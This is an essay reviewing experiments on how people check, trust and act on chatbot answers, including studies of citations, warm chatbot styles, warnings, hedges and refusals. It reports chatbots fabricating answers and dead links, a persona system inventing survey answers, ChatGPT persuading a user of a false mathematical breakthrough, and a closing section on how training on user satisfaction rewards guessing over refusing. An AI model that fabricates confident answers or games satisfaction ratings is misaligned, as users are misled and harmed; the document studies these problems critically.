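The third group in that experiment had to search, but nobody makes users search outside an experiment. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) let its 199 participants choose whether to search. Each answered six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, and three of the six suggestions were wrong. Participants could click a button next to the suggestion to open a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

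Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for every question, and 63 opened none for any question. Checking seems to be mostly an existing habit. But 115 participants wrote that they checked under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong, and only 33 said they always checked.

Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether participants checked its answers elsewhere. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where 308 people could click on links below a chatbot's answers. They opened a link for 25% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right ones. If a click counts as a sign of doubt, d′ is about −0.05, which means that clicks did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. This is what one would expect if people check answers that sound wrong,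 but false answers sound like true ones.

In Yazan and colleagues' data, people who trusted chatbots were much less likely to visit other websites and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it." Yazan and colleagues treat trust as something people had before the experiment, but they measured it afterwards. Participants who looked things up and found that other sources contradicted the chatbot would have had good reason to report less trust, so part of the link may exist because checking lowered trust.

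People were also more likely to consult websites when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. That belief made them reject both its wrong and its right answers more often. People familiar with AI terms were no more likely to check, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they found.

#### When looking it up doesn't help

Participants who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate than those who visited fewer. Yazan and colleagues think this was because people started from the chatbot's answer and stopped at the first page that agreed with it.

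The choice of questions probably matters at least as much. Yazan and colleagues wrote most of the questions around facts on which web pages disagree, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, the chatbot might say that Asian elephants were the first to pass the mirror test, when bottlenose dolphins had passed it five years earlier. The elephant study is more famous, so a quick search could easily support the false answer. Nahar and colleagues used questions for which the search results usually contained the truth, and searching helped in their study. A question about combining warfarin and ibuprofen is more like the ones Nahar and colleagues used, because medical sites agree about that combination. A question about whether an unusual supplement is safe may be more like the ones Yazan and colleagues used.

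Yazan and colleagues recommend checking a chatbot's answers with other AI tools, such as a second chatbot or Google's AI summaries, but their data support this only weakly. Participants who generally used other AI tools were more accurate than those who didn't, but the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they used them more. Using the tools was also associated with significantly better answers only when the first chatbot had been right, so they may have reassured people about true answers more than they exposed false ones. A second chatbot can expose an error, as one did for Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT had persuaded that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. But two models trained on much the same text can also share a mistake. Asking the same model whether it is sure is an even weaker check, because it adds no new source.

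#### Friendly chatbots

A chatbot's manner also affects how readily people agree with it. Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a neutral chatbot and half a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep exploring the topic. The odds that a participant agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. The estimate for right answers was nearly the same size and just missed significance, so warmth probably makes people more agreeable in general (a shift in response bias), although Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. Warmth had no significant effect on how much participants checked.

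In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested conversational style and a checking tool in one experiment with 477 participants, who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. McVerry (2026) describes the set-up in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, written for Penn State, where Sundar works. Each participant sent the assistant one of several prepared questions and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants found the same kind of falsehood more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that chatty answers suppress the common belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements.

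Some participants could click a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and others had to click it before they could continue. A third group saw only a small icon indicating that the information might be wrong, and the rest had none of these. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked. Belief in the false claims fell only among people who clicked, and the icon alone did not reduce it.

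Nearly half is a better rate than Kim and colleagues saw for links, possibly because pressing a button is less work than reading a web page. But people who chose to press it may have been more doubtful to begin with. Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether the button would also have reduced belief in true answers. A real button would be only as reliable as the source it consulted, and if it ran on the same model, it wouldn't give the user an independent check.

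### Why sources help more than explanations

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and increasingly they add links. Either could help a user catch a mistake, but Kim and colleagues found by experiment that the two have different effects.

Each of the 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. One question was whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young (they don't, because echidnas lay eggs too). Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table gives the shares of answers that participants agreed with and the d′ calculated from them.

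| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that participants preferred the wrong answers to the right ones. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the false answer tended to be the one that sounded plausible. Because easier questions would give different values, the comparison between the rows is more informative than the values themselves.

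Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, but more with right ones. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Only answers with links produced a positive d′.

Blanchard and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A link makes checking easier because the user doesn't have to find a page, whereas an explanation may only make the answer feel complete. Consistent with this, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time when a wrong answer came alone, but only 28% of the time when it came with an explanation. The explanation satisfied them, even though it came from the same model as the wrong answer it supported.

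An explanation can help users notice a wrong answer if it contradicts itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that work out to about half. Participants still agreed with these three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

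The last row of the table, an explanation with links, is closest to what a chatbot with web search gives its users today. The explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the links, and people accepted 77% of the wrong answers, almost exactly as many as when they had neither.

#### What a citation has to do

A citation protects a user from a false answer only if the source exists, the user opens it, and the source supports or contradicts the claim.

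Kim and colleagues' experiment made checking sources easier than it might otherwise be, because all of the links led to real and relevant pages, which tended to be accurate. In an earlier part of their research, 16 people used ChatGPT as it was in mid-2024, and some links would not open or led to pages with nothing relevant on them. Yazan and colleagues also found that their chatbot sometimes gave dead links, so they regenerated answers until the links worked. Users at home don't have anyone to screen out dead links for them. A user who can't find a fabricated trial may also assume it is real, since many real trials are behind paywalls or hard to find.

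Then the user has to open the link. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. Yazan and colleagues' participants almost entirely ignored the links their chatbot supplied and preferred to search for themselves. Those links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited.

Unopened links can still make people more confident. Participants who got a wrong answer with links rated their confidence in their own final answer at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who got the wrong answer without links. Several said the presence of links alone made an answer more credible. A fabricated citation would have the same effect on anyone who didn't click it.

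Opening a link doesn't guarantee a right answer either. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a real and relevant source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of those who still answered wrongly may have skimmed the page or looked for the sentence that agreed with Theta. The 13-point gain may overstate the effect of clicking, because careful people click more.

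A real page may also fail to address the claim. Suppose the chatbot tells the warfarin patient that ibuprofen is fine and links to a health service's page about ibuprofen for joint pain. The page is real and accurate, but the patient needs its list of people who should not take the drug. If they read only the part about joint pain, they will come away reassured.

Checking works when the source is good and the user reads it properly. One of the 16 ChatGPT users had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The user first thought the answer was correct, then read the sources, saw the mistake and corrected it.

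### Acting on the answer

Most evidence on reliance comes from studies in which acting on advice means choosing an option or giving a rating. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) came closer to personal advice. It used 18 legal problems about traffic, planning and property, inspired by real questions on a British internet forum. In one, a landlord had first allowed a tenant's dog and now wanted to use it as grounds for eviction. For each problem, ChatGPT wrote one paragraph of advice and specialist lawyers wrote another. Across three experiments, 288 people living in Britain read the advice.

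In the first experiment, 100 people rated, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half of them knew who had written each piece. Those who didn't know gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. Those who did know gave 7.42 and 7.30, a difference that could easily be chance. In a second experiment, 78 people who weren't told the source also rated ChatGPT's advice higher on average, by 7.08 to 6.82.

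The preference for ChatGPT is small. The more important result may be that people were willing to act on nearly all the advice, whether lawyers or ChatGPT had written it. Telling people that ChatGPT had written the advice did not lower its rating, although telling them that a lawyer had written it raised the rating by about half a point.

In the third experiment, 110 other people tried to tell which advice came from a lawyer and which came from ChatGPT. If they had compared one piece of each, they would have ranked them correctly about 59% of the time (a d′ of about 0.3), compared with 50% by guessing. Their ability to recognize machine-written advice was too weak to be of much use, and recognizing it would not have told them whether the advice was wrong.

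Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was accurate, so the ratings can't show that people were willing to act on hallucinations. The cases they printed do show how much accuracy can matter. In one, the council had told someone to put up a basic timber fence instead of a metal one. ChatGPT advised them to comply, citing several sections of planning law. The lawyer wrote that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Each participant saw only one of the two answers, and ChatGPT's contained no indication that the other existed.

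The participants had no fence dispute of their own and nothing at stake, so their ratings are a better measure of how convincing the advice was than of what they would have done. People in a real dispute might be more careful, or more eager for an answer.

#### When there is nothing to check against

A simulated person's answers can be even harder to check than a chatbot's legal opinion. Companies sometimes use personas, invented customers who each stand for a group of real ones, to think about what people want. Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *You Always Get an Answer*, studied a system that sorts survey respondents into groups and uses a language model to let users chat with a persona for each group. They gave 54 people a series of questions to ask, including one that couldn't be answered from the survey data, so the right response was that there was no answer.

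The persona made up a plausible answer 52% of the time, even though the system retrieves survey data to keep its answers grounded. Users accepted the incorrect answer 57% of the time, and they were significantly more likely to get the question wrong when the persona had made up an answer. They had never seen the survey, and the persona's answers appeared to come from it.

The sample is small, and a persona for market research is quite different from a health adviser. But someone who shows a chatbot one text message and asks whether their sister is angry with them is in much the same position. They can't tell whether the model based its answer on the message or made it up. They could check with their sister, but they were hoping to avoid asking her.

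Some people rely on a chatbot even when the correct information is easy to find. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, an airline's chatbot misled a passenger while the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, so the passenger did not have to bear the cost of failing to check. A tribunal can't undo the consequences for someone who acts on a similar answer about a drug.

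### When the model knows the answer and the user still goes wrong

People can also end up with a wrong answer even when the model would have given a right one. Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read descriptions of people with symptoms, drawn from ten medical scenarios. They had to decide what each person should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

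When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People working with the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group, working without a language model, chose the right course of action about as often. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* points out that people with a language model were worse at identifying conditions than those without one.

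Subtracting the models' failure rate from that of people using them gives a rough estimate of how much failure came from the interaction rather than from gaps in the models' medical knowledge. In identifying conditions, people with a model failed in at least 65.5% of cases and the models alone in only 5.1%, so at least 60 percentage points came from the interaction. In choosing a course of action, people with a model failed in at least 55.8% of cases, but the models alone failed in 43.7%, which leaves only about 12 points for the interaction. The common summary of the study, that models know medicine and people don't know how to use them, fits the first task but not the second.

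The subtraction is only an approximation because it assumes that people would have followed the model's mistakes as well as its good advice, although some may have overruled a bad suggestion. It also groups quite different problems under "what happened between them". Bean and colleagues found that people and models exchanged information incompletely, and that people had trouble using the model's suggestions. A model given only half the symptoms may well give a wrong answer, and the subtraction counts that answer as a failure of exchange.

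Suppose the patient with the sore knee asks only whether ibuprofen is good for joint pain and doesn't mention warfarin. The chatbot correctly answers yes. There is no hallucination to notice, and checking the answer would confirm it. The danger comes from taking ibuprofen with warfarin. A pharmacist would ask what else the patient was taking, because people who need advice often don't know which details matter.

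The participants decided for imaginary patients, and the models date from 2024. People with real symptoms know them better than someone reading a vignette, though they may also be frightened. A newer model that asked for missing details could close part of the gap. Medical training alone doesn't seem to close it. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* also describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians reasoned no better about diagnoses with a language model than with their usual resources, even though the model did very well on its own.

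### What a user can look up

Nearly all these experiments used questions with one right answer, because researchers need to know who was wrong. Such questions are the easiest part of personal advice to check. A user can look up a maximum dose, a notice period or a tax deadline in an official source and compare it with the chatbot's answer. The evidence from Nahar and colleagues applies best to these questions. The main obstacle is that people don't know which numbers to look up, and looking up all of them would defeat the purpose of asking.

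A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband cannot look up the answer, because a search will only return other people's opinions about other marriages. But she can check the claims that the advice rests on. If one claim is that couples in her situation nearly always separate within two years, she can look for research that supports it, and if there is none, she can discard the claim and see how much of the argument remains. If another is that her husband's silence shows contempt, she can ask him or a friend who knows them both. The friend may also be wrong, but has met the husband, while the chatbot has only her account of him.

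Links protect users less here. A page about contempt in marriage may be real, relevant and accurate without showing that a particular husband feels contempt. Comparing an answer with a reliable page, the check that helped most in the experiments, is therefore least useful for the judgements that people nearly always ask chatbots to make for them, such as whether they or somebody else behaved badly.

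A user can at least compare a prediction with general figures, such as how long a strained knee usually takes to heal, though such figures are worse for a decision such as resigning from a job. If a chatbot lists the pages it consulted, the user can open them to check whether they contain the advice, but this doesn't show whether the model based its advice on them.

### Whether the user would do better without the chatbot

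There is a good case against the rule that people should check a chatbot's answer before acting on it. Many people who ask a chatbot have no reliable source to hand. The lawyers in Schneiders and colleagues' study, who were working for free, often took days or weeks to produce a paragraph. A tenant with a letter from the landlord may have no lawyer, and the realistic alternatives are a forum, a relative's opinion or doing nothing.

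The chatbot is often the better option in that comparison. The students in Pak and colleagues' quiz accepted most of the chatbot's false answers but still scored far higher than those who worked alone. The people Rani and colleagues tested on news also did much better while a chatbot was helping them. Yazan and colleagues review several comparisons of chatbots with search engines in which people did about equally well with either but put in less effort with the chatbot.

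Other sources mislead people too. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. Doubting a chatbot too much also causes problems. Some of Yazan and colleagues' own participants looked elsewhere for every question because they assumed the chatbot couldn't be trusted, and people who thought a question was beyond it rejected correct answers. Ignoring a chatbot's correct advice to call an ambulance is a worse mistake than believing most hallucinations.

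But the comparisons don't all favour the chatbot. Bean and colleagues' control group had the resources that most people have at home, and did no worse than the people who had a language model. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on medical questions in which people with both an AI and web search were less accurate than people without the AI. The chatbot looked good in the quiz because the students' only alternative was their own memory.

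An average score also treats all mistakes as equal, and in advice they aren't. If a true answer brings a benefit *B*, a false one does harm *H*, and doing nothing is worth zero, then acting on an unchecked answer pays only when the chance that it is true exceeds

*H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If a wrong answer to a quiz question loses no more than a right one gains, any answer with better than even odds is worth using. But suppose that a serious bleed is 99 times as bad for the warfarin patient as a night without knee pain is good. The patient should then take the ibuprofen only if the chatbot's "yes" is more than 99% likely to be true. A chatbot that gets one answer in twenty wrong is right only 95% of the time, and waiting to phone the pharmacist means just one uncomfortable night.

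However, if the tenant has to answer the landlord by tomorrow, and the chatbot has drafted a letter that is probably right about the law, sending it is likely to be better than sending nothing. The tenant would still be wise to spend ten minutes looking up the one section of the act the letter depends on.

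## Warnings, hedges and refusals that come before the user acts

The tenant could use those ten minutes better if the chatbot marked the part of the letter most likely to be wrong. Chatbots and the companies that run them have three ways to acknowledge in advance that an answer may be false. A warning is a general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, like the line that accompanies ChatGPT's answers. A hedge expresses uncertainty about a particular answer, as in "I'm not sure, but I think the notice period is two months". A refusal, as used here, is a statement that the model can't answer because it lacks the knowledge.

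How much a user learns from a warning or a hedge depends on how much more often it comes with false answers than with true ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the answer is false, given the signal = odds beforehand × P(signal | false answer) ÷ P(signal | true answer)

Suppose one answer in five is false. A warning attached to every answer appears equally often with true and false ones, so the chance that a given answer is false stays at 20%. A hedge that appears three times as often with false answers as with true ones raises that chance to 43%. A refusal prevents the model from misleading the user on that question, but the user also loses whatever the model would have got right.

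A warning can still help someone who thinks chatbots are never wrong. It may also make people read more carefully, as it seems to have done in the 2024 experiment where warned readers got better at spotting fabrications. Someone who has scrolled past the same warning every day for two years probably gets neither benefit.

### The notice under every answer

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three case descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. Randomly selected students saw the notice displayed prominently with the feedback. The switching rate was 15.9% with the notice and 15.3% without it.

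The paper's title is stronger than its data justify. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, or very roughly switching rates between 8% and 32%. The notice could have halved or doubled the switching rate, and a trial of this size might not have detected the change.

The students were also hard to make more sceptical. On a scale from 0 (not moving towards an adviser's opinion at all) to 1 (adopting it completely), they scored 0.15, half the average in an earlier meta-analysis of advice experiments. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with them was already too low to fall much further. The warfarin patient has no diagnosis of their own to defend and may trust the chatbot far more, so a warning could have a larger effect.

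The trial can't show whether the notice helps people catch hallucinations, because none of the advice was plainly false. Every case contained signs of both diagnoses, so a student's decision to switch or keep a diagnosis doesn't show whether they could spot an error. In signal detection terms, the trial could measure a change in response bias but not in sensitivity. The notice may have led students to read more closely. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of students with the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of students without it, a difference just short of significance.

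Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, used material that really was misleading. Most of the 603 American adults in their first experiment read a one-sided, ChatGPT-generated article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. One group saw ChatGPT's own notice at the end. Another first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems pick up human biases and sometimes produce outright falsehoods. A control group read an article about a retired radio host instead.

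Afterwards, participants rated how much they trusted AI-generated information and how much they agreed with statements about economic policy. The misleading article shifted people's opinions whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human author. The notice had no significant effect on trust in AI or on the article's influence. The long passage lowered trust in AI, but people who read it were swayed by the article about as much as those who hadn't.

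The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article full of fabrications, including a Professor Michael Roberts whose research had supposedly found a 30% increase in innovation after tax incentives. The passage about AI was longer this time and specifically described fake experts and invented statistics. Trust in AI fell again. The article's influence fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which could have been chance (p = 0.071).

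Another group read a short note after the article instead. According to the note, fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and critics had raised several objections to the theory. The note significantly reduced the article's influence, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the data don't establish that it worked better than the passage. The opinions of people who read both the passage and the note did not differ significantly from the control group's.

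Someone can therefore become more suspicious of AI yet still believe what a particular AI has written. Spearing and colleagues think the warned readers didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. The warfarin patient is in the same position, because a warning that AI invents clinical trials doesn't show whether this trial is invented.

The experiments are better evidence about persuasion than about belief in particular fabrications. Both used the same questionnaire, and Professor Roberts appeared only in the second article, so the questionnaire can't have included a question about whether he existed. A reader could have decided he was invented and still been persuaded that tax cuts are a good idea. An article is also less personal than a chat about one's own problem.

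Blanchard and colleagues describe another experiment, by Bo, Wan and Anderson, in which 400 people used a chatbot's advice to solve logic problems or estimate quantities from images. One version kept a disclaimer on the screen throughout. The disclaimer and the two other measures tested all reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the experiment, but people generally got no better at judging when to rely on the chatbot. One would expect this result from a notice that makes people warier of all advice, right or wrong. Some people also became more confident after judging badly.

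### Warnings about a particular weakness

A warning would be more informative if it named the kind of answer that tends to be wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tried this with 225 people and a simulated AI. Participants told real hotel reviews from fake ones, labelled satellite photographs or identified birds. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's suggestions and a statement that it was 90% accurate. The rest also saw, on ten of their 30 items, a note about how badly the AI did on items of that type, for instance that it confused two classes 80% of the time.

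The simulated AI was right on 95% of ordinary items. Each task also had two types of item on which its accuracy was only 40% and 20%.

People who saw the notes were more accurate than people working alone on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite photographs. In no task were they significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without the notes. Of the six types of item that the notes described, performance improved significantly on only one, a pair of woodpecker species. The AI's wrong suggestions had made people worse at telling these birds apart than people with no AI at all, and the note undid the damage. The review by Blanchard and colleagues credits the notes with improving error checking and appropriate reliance across all three tasks, which is more than these results support. (Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed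 modest benefits.)

The hotel reviews show how hard it can be to use such a warning. The AI was right about only 20% of the reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Every review was either real or fake, so anyone who read the note could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Yet people with the notes did not do significantly better on these reviews. With the woodpeckers, participants could look at the picture again, but Cabrera and colleagues suspect that with the reviews they didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

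A chatbot could carry a similar note, perhaps that it is often wrong about medicines that doctors rarely prescribe together. The patient could then call a pharmacist, but they would have to know whether their own combination is rare, and most patients don't.

### Hedges

A hedge avoids that problem because it is attached to the answer it concerns. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some on their own and others with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people were less confident in it, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.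 Kim and colleagues therefore recommend testing the wording of hedges on users before releasing a model widely.

A hedge that makes users less likely to agree with the chatbot will make them less accurate if the hedged answers are mostly right and the users' own guesses are poor.

#### When a hedge helps

The model in the earlier example gives 88 answers, 18 of them false. Here are three ways its hedges could be distributed among the answers if it hedges on 24 of the 88.

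| Where the hedges fall | False among the 24 hedged answers | False among the 64 unhedged answers | d′ of the hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More often on false answers | 12 (50%) | 6 (9%) | 1.4 |
| At random | about 5 (20%) | about 13 (20%) | 0 |
| More often on true answers | 2 (8%) | 16 (25%) | −0.7 |

In the first case, a user who looks up only the hedged answers can catch 12 of the 18 false answers with 24 searches. In the second, the same number of searches catches about 5. In the third, it catches 2, and the answers the user doesn't check are false more often than the model's answers overall. The third case could happen if a developer trained a model to be cautious about medicine in general, so that it hedged on well-known facts about aspirin but stated an obscure tax rule without a hedge.

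Expressions of confidence are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so "70% sure" answers should be right 70% of the time. In the first row of the table, both kinds of answer would be calibrated if a hedge meant "even odds" and an unhedged answer meant "about 90% sure". If the hedges are placed at random but the user still reads them that way, the user will distrust 24 answers and trust 64 others that are no more likely to be right.

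To be useful, hedges must be not only calibrated but also more common on false answers than on true ones. A model that added "I'm 80% sure" to all 88 answers would be almost perfectly calibrated, since 70 of them are right. But the hedge would only be a general warning, and the user couldn't tell from it which 18 answers are false.

Even good hedges leave some errors unmarked. In the best case in the table, only 91% of the unhedged answers are true. That may be good enough for the tenant, who can send the unhedged paragraphs and look up the rest. The warfarin patient needed more than 99%, so should ring the pharmacist whether or not the chatbot hedges.

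#### What the model's own probabilities can add

The probabilities a language model computes for its words can help show which of its answers are wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the model's confidence, as measured by these probabilities, with people's confidence in the same answers. Their calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence. Their discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

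People overestimated how accurate the answers were when models gave their usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. In an account published by his university, UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers describes the problem as "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

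The models' ordinary prose had therefore left out information that users could have used. Developers would have to add it, since users can't see the probabilities. It would help only as far as those probabilities separate true answers from false ones, and a model can give a high probability to a falsehood that its training text repeated many times.

#### What users make of the words

A model's maker also has to choose words that users will interpret correctly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how the phrase introducing an answer affected how often people chose to rely on it.

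| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that about 25 people judged each phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore come down to four people, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to explain that way. Almost no one relied on the answer when the model openly admitted doubt, while 68% did when it said "I would answer it's", which commits the model to very little. A developer who wants to convey a probability of 80% can't assume that "pretty sure" will convey it.

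For many personal questions, nobody can check whether a hedge is calibrated. If a chatbot says it is "fairly sure" that a user should leave her husband, nobody can mark a set of similar answers right or wrong to see how often "fairly sure" advice is correct. It would be more useful for the chatbot to hedge the facts behind its advice. For example, "I'm guessing that he is angry, because you've told me only about last weekend" shows the user what the guess is based on and what she could ask her husband.

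### Refusals

A model that refuses whenever it is likely to be wrong protects its users even if they ignore hedges. In the earlier comparison of two models with the same knowledge, refusing cut false answers from about 18 to about 1.

Refusing also has a downside. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate when it answered, but refused 57% of the questions it should have been able to answer. A patient who gets no answer to an easy question about warfarin may go to a worse source.

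Nahar and colleagues studied how people feel about refusals when the alternative might be a false answer. In February 2026 they recruited 599 adults in the United States, most of whom used AI tools at least a few times a week. Each participant saw 18 questions, one at a time, each with a chatbot's response that appeared as if the chatbot were typing it. The questions covered subjects such as health, law and finance, and included whether spicy food can cause ulcers and how to prevent someone from choking during a seizure.

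Nahar and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write all the responses in advance, including deliberately false ones. For example, the false answer to whether American lawyers may lie for their clients was that they may "bend the truth" to protect them. Refusals read "I'm unable to answer that question." In two of the five groups, the refusal came with a reason, either that the chatbot had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

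| Group | True, false and refused | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No refusals | 9, 9, 0 | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Few, no reason given | 8, 8, 2 | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Few, with a reason | 8, 8, 2 | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Many, no reason given | 7, 7, 4 | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Many, with a reason | 7, 7, 4 | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

People were much more satisfied with false answers than with refusals in every group. Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare, but when they were common the improvement was small and not significant. Even rare refusals with reasons slightly lowered average satisfaction across the 18 responses, from 3.38 to 3.21.

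Participants rated the accuracy of true answers at about 3.9 out of 5 and false ones at about 3.1, so they had some sense of which was which. But 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so on average they were unsure about the false answers, and many probably believed them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people prefer an answer they know is false to no answer.

At the end, people agreed in principle that refusing is more ethical than risking false information (4.1 out of 5), and were on average neutral about whether they would rather get some answer than none (3.0). The low satisfaction scores may partly reflect the wording of the question, which was how satisfied they were with "the AI's answer", because a refusal doesn't contain an answer.

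The refusals were also stranger than real ones should be, because Nahar and colleagues assigned them to questions regardless of difficulty. A participant might see the chatbot fail to answer whether tap water is safe to drink. People might be more forgiving if it refused only obscure questions. They might also prefer a partial answer or a suggestion of whom to ask, neither of which the experiment included. Participants also had no personal stake in the answers, so a false one did not harm them.

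#### People who dislike uncertainty

Participants also rated themselves on statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain", which together measure the need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over ambiguity. The difference in satisfaction between answers and refusals was nearly the same whatever a participant's need for closure, though people with a high need might be expected to mind refusals more.

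People who scored high on the need for closure distinguished less well between true and false answers. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people who scored low. They also rated the chatbot that never refused higher overall than those that did, by about 0.4 points out of 5, while refusals made no significant difference to the overall rating among participants as a whole. The people who most want a chatbot that always answers therefore seem to be somewhat worse at noticing when its answers are false. Someone who asks late at night whether a partner is about to leave may be in a similar state of mind, whatever their usual temperament, but the experiment measured only the trait.

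#### Whether a refusal makes the other answers more credible

Participants rated the answers of the chatbots that sometimes refused as no more accurate or confident than those of the chatbot that never refused, even though a chatbot's answers deserve more trust if it refuses when it is unsure.

Participants in this experiment had no reason to rate the refusing chatbot higher if they judged each answer on its content, because half of the answers were false in every group, however often the chatbot refused. The result shows that people don't automatically take refusals as a sign of care. Testing whether they would learn to trust a model that refused selectively would take an experiment in which refusals mostly replaced false answers.

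#### What this means for training on ratings

Developers who train a model on users' satisfaction would be rewarding it for guessing. Take the refusal's best case in the table, where refusals were rare and came with a reason. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected rating is

3.77*p* + 2.99(1 − *p*)

which is never below 2.99, while a refusal earns 1.91. The model would do better to guess even if it were certain to be wrong. This is a stronger incentive than the one Kalai and colleagues found in standard tests, where a guess that is certain to be wrong scores the same as "I don't know".

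Better raters would only partly solve the problem. Even if they recognised every false answer and gave it the lowest rating, 1, guessing would still score higher on average than refusing whenever the model had more than about a one-in-three chance of being right. A refusal would score as well as a guess with even odds only if false answers were rated about 0, which is below the bottom of the scale. Developers would therefore have to add their own penalty for false answers.

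These calculations treat satisfaction ratings as the whole reward. In actual training, raters often choose between two responses, and developers can combine those choices with checks for accuracy. Some evidently do something similar, since Gemini 4 Argon refuses nearly all the questions it can't answer on AA-Omniscience. If its users are like these participants, though, those refusals go against what they want in the moment. Nahar and colleagues warn that user dissatisfaction is not a sufficient reason to make a model refuse less.

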